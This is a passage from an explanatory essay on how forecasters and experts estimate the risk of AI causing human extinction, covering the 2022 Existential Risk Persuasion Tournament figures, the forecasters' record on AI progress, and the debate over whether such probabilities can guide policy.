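Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the September warnings didn't specify the hazard. If the fear is that AI will help someone make a supervirus, biologists know more than AI researchers about whether such a virus is possible and how to stop it. This is a fair criticism of the last step in the chain, where AI researchers have no special knowledge. It's less convincing as a reason to worry about viruses instead of AI, because any danger that AI adds to viruses is part of AI risk.

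### The 2022 tournament and its forecasters' record

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose nuclear forecasts appear above, also covered AI. Its AI forecasts predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

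The superforecasters therefore thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, against 1.9% for a nuclear one. The experts' figures give 25% for AI. Both groups apparently thought a catastrophe caused by AI would be much harder to survive than one caused by nuclear weapons.

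The superforecasters' record on AI since then has been poor. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

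Newer forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in one survey expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed.

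This record is mainly evidence about the first step of the chain, whether and when someone builds superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superforecaster's 0.38% came from a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it would then kill everyone. Even if superintelligence by 2100 were certain, the estimate would only double, to 0.76%. To reach Hubinger's 10%, the superforecaster would also have to change their mind about the later steps, and the record of progress is little evidence about those. Estimates for earlier dates could change much more. If someone gave superintelligence by 2030 a 1% chance and should have said 30%, their estimate of that part of the risk would be 30 times too low.

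The institute's 2026 forecasts can be adjusted in the same way. The experts' 2% for 2050 is much closer to their figure for slow progress than to their 5% for rapid progress. If they are underestimating the pace again, the 5% better reflects their own view of the danger.

Faster progress may also affect the later steps directly. Forecasters on the panel argued that it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, which would make AI harder to control. But AI has advanced faster than superforecasters expected without causing a catastrophe, which should somewhat reassure anyone who had expected today's systems to be dangerous. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters and less wrong about progress, but that doesn't show that their worry was justified, because someone can be right about how fast AI will advance and wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

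Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. The institute now publishes AI forecasts of catastrophic risks, which it can repeat cheaply as the evidence changes. But AI forecasters, like human ones, have no past cases of human extinction to practise on.

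### Whether the figures are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base decisions on estimates of this risk. They see three ways to estimate a probability: count similar past cases, calculate it from a theory, or ask people for their judgement. For extinction by AI, they think there are no suitable past cases and no adequate theory, which leaves only judgement.

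They also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't help much with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 rare events a 1% chance, when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Probably none will happen, but there would be a 37% chance of that even if 1% were right, so the mistake would be hard to detect. The usual scoring method, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, would penalize the forecaster by only 0.0001 per question. A superforecaster could have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of 100, in either direction.

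This is a strong argument against treating 3% and 0.38% as measurements that differ by a known amount, but not against all forecasts about AI. Narayanan himself co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which collects precise predictions that people can later check.

But governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not they trust the numbers, and a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a government would accept its cost to save 100,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 8,000, so the government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%. But rejecting the measure as too costly also requires a judgement about probability, namely that the risk is below 1 in 8,000. Governments have never had a reliable probability for nuclear war either,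 and few people think they should have ignored the risk until they had one.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the "tenth of the risk" is another guess, and that the same reasoning could justify an expensive defence against any imagined disaster. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Their preference makes sense for cheap measures such as reporting incidents and testing systems before release. It doesn't settle whether to slow down or ban superintelligence development, which could cost a great deal if the danger is small and save everyone if it is large.

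The RAND team also doubted that forecasts should guide policy. Governments can watch for the abilities that the team thought an AI would need to cause human extinction, and make them harder to acquire, without agreeing on how likely an AI is to acquire them.
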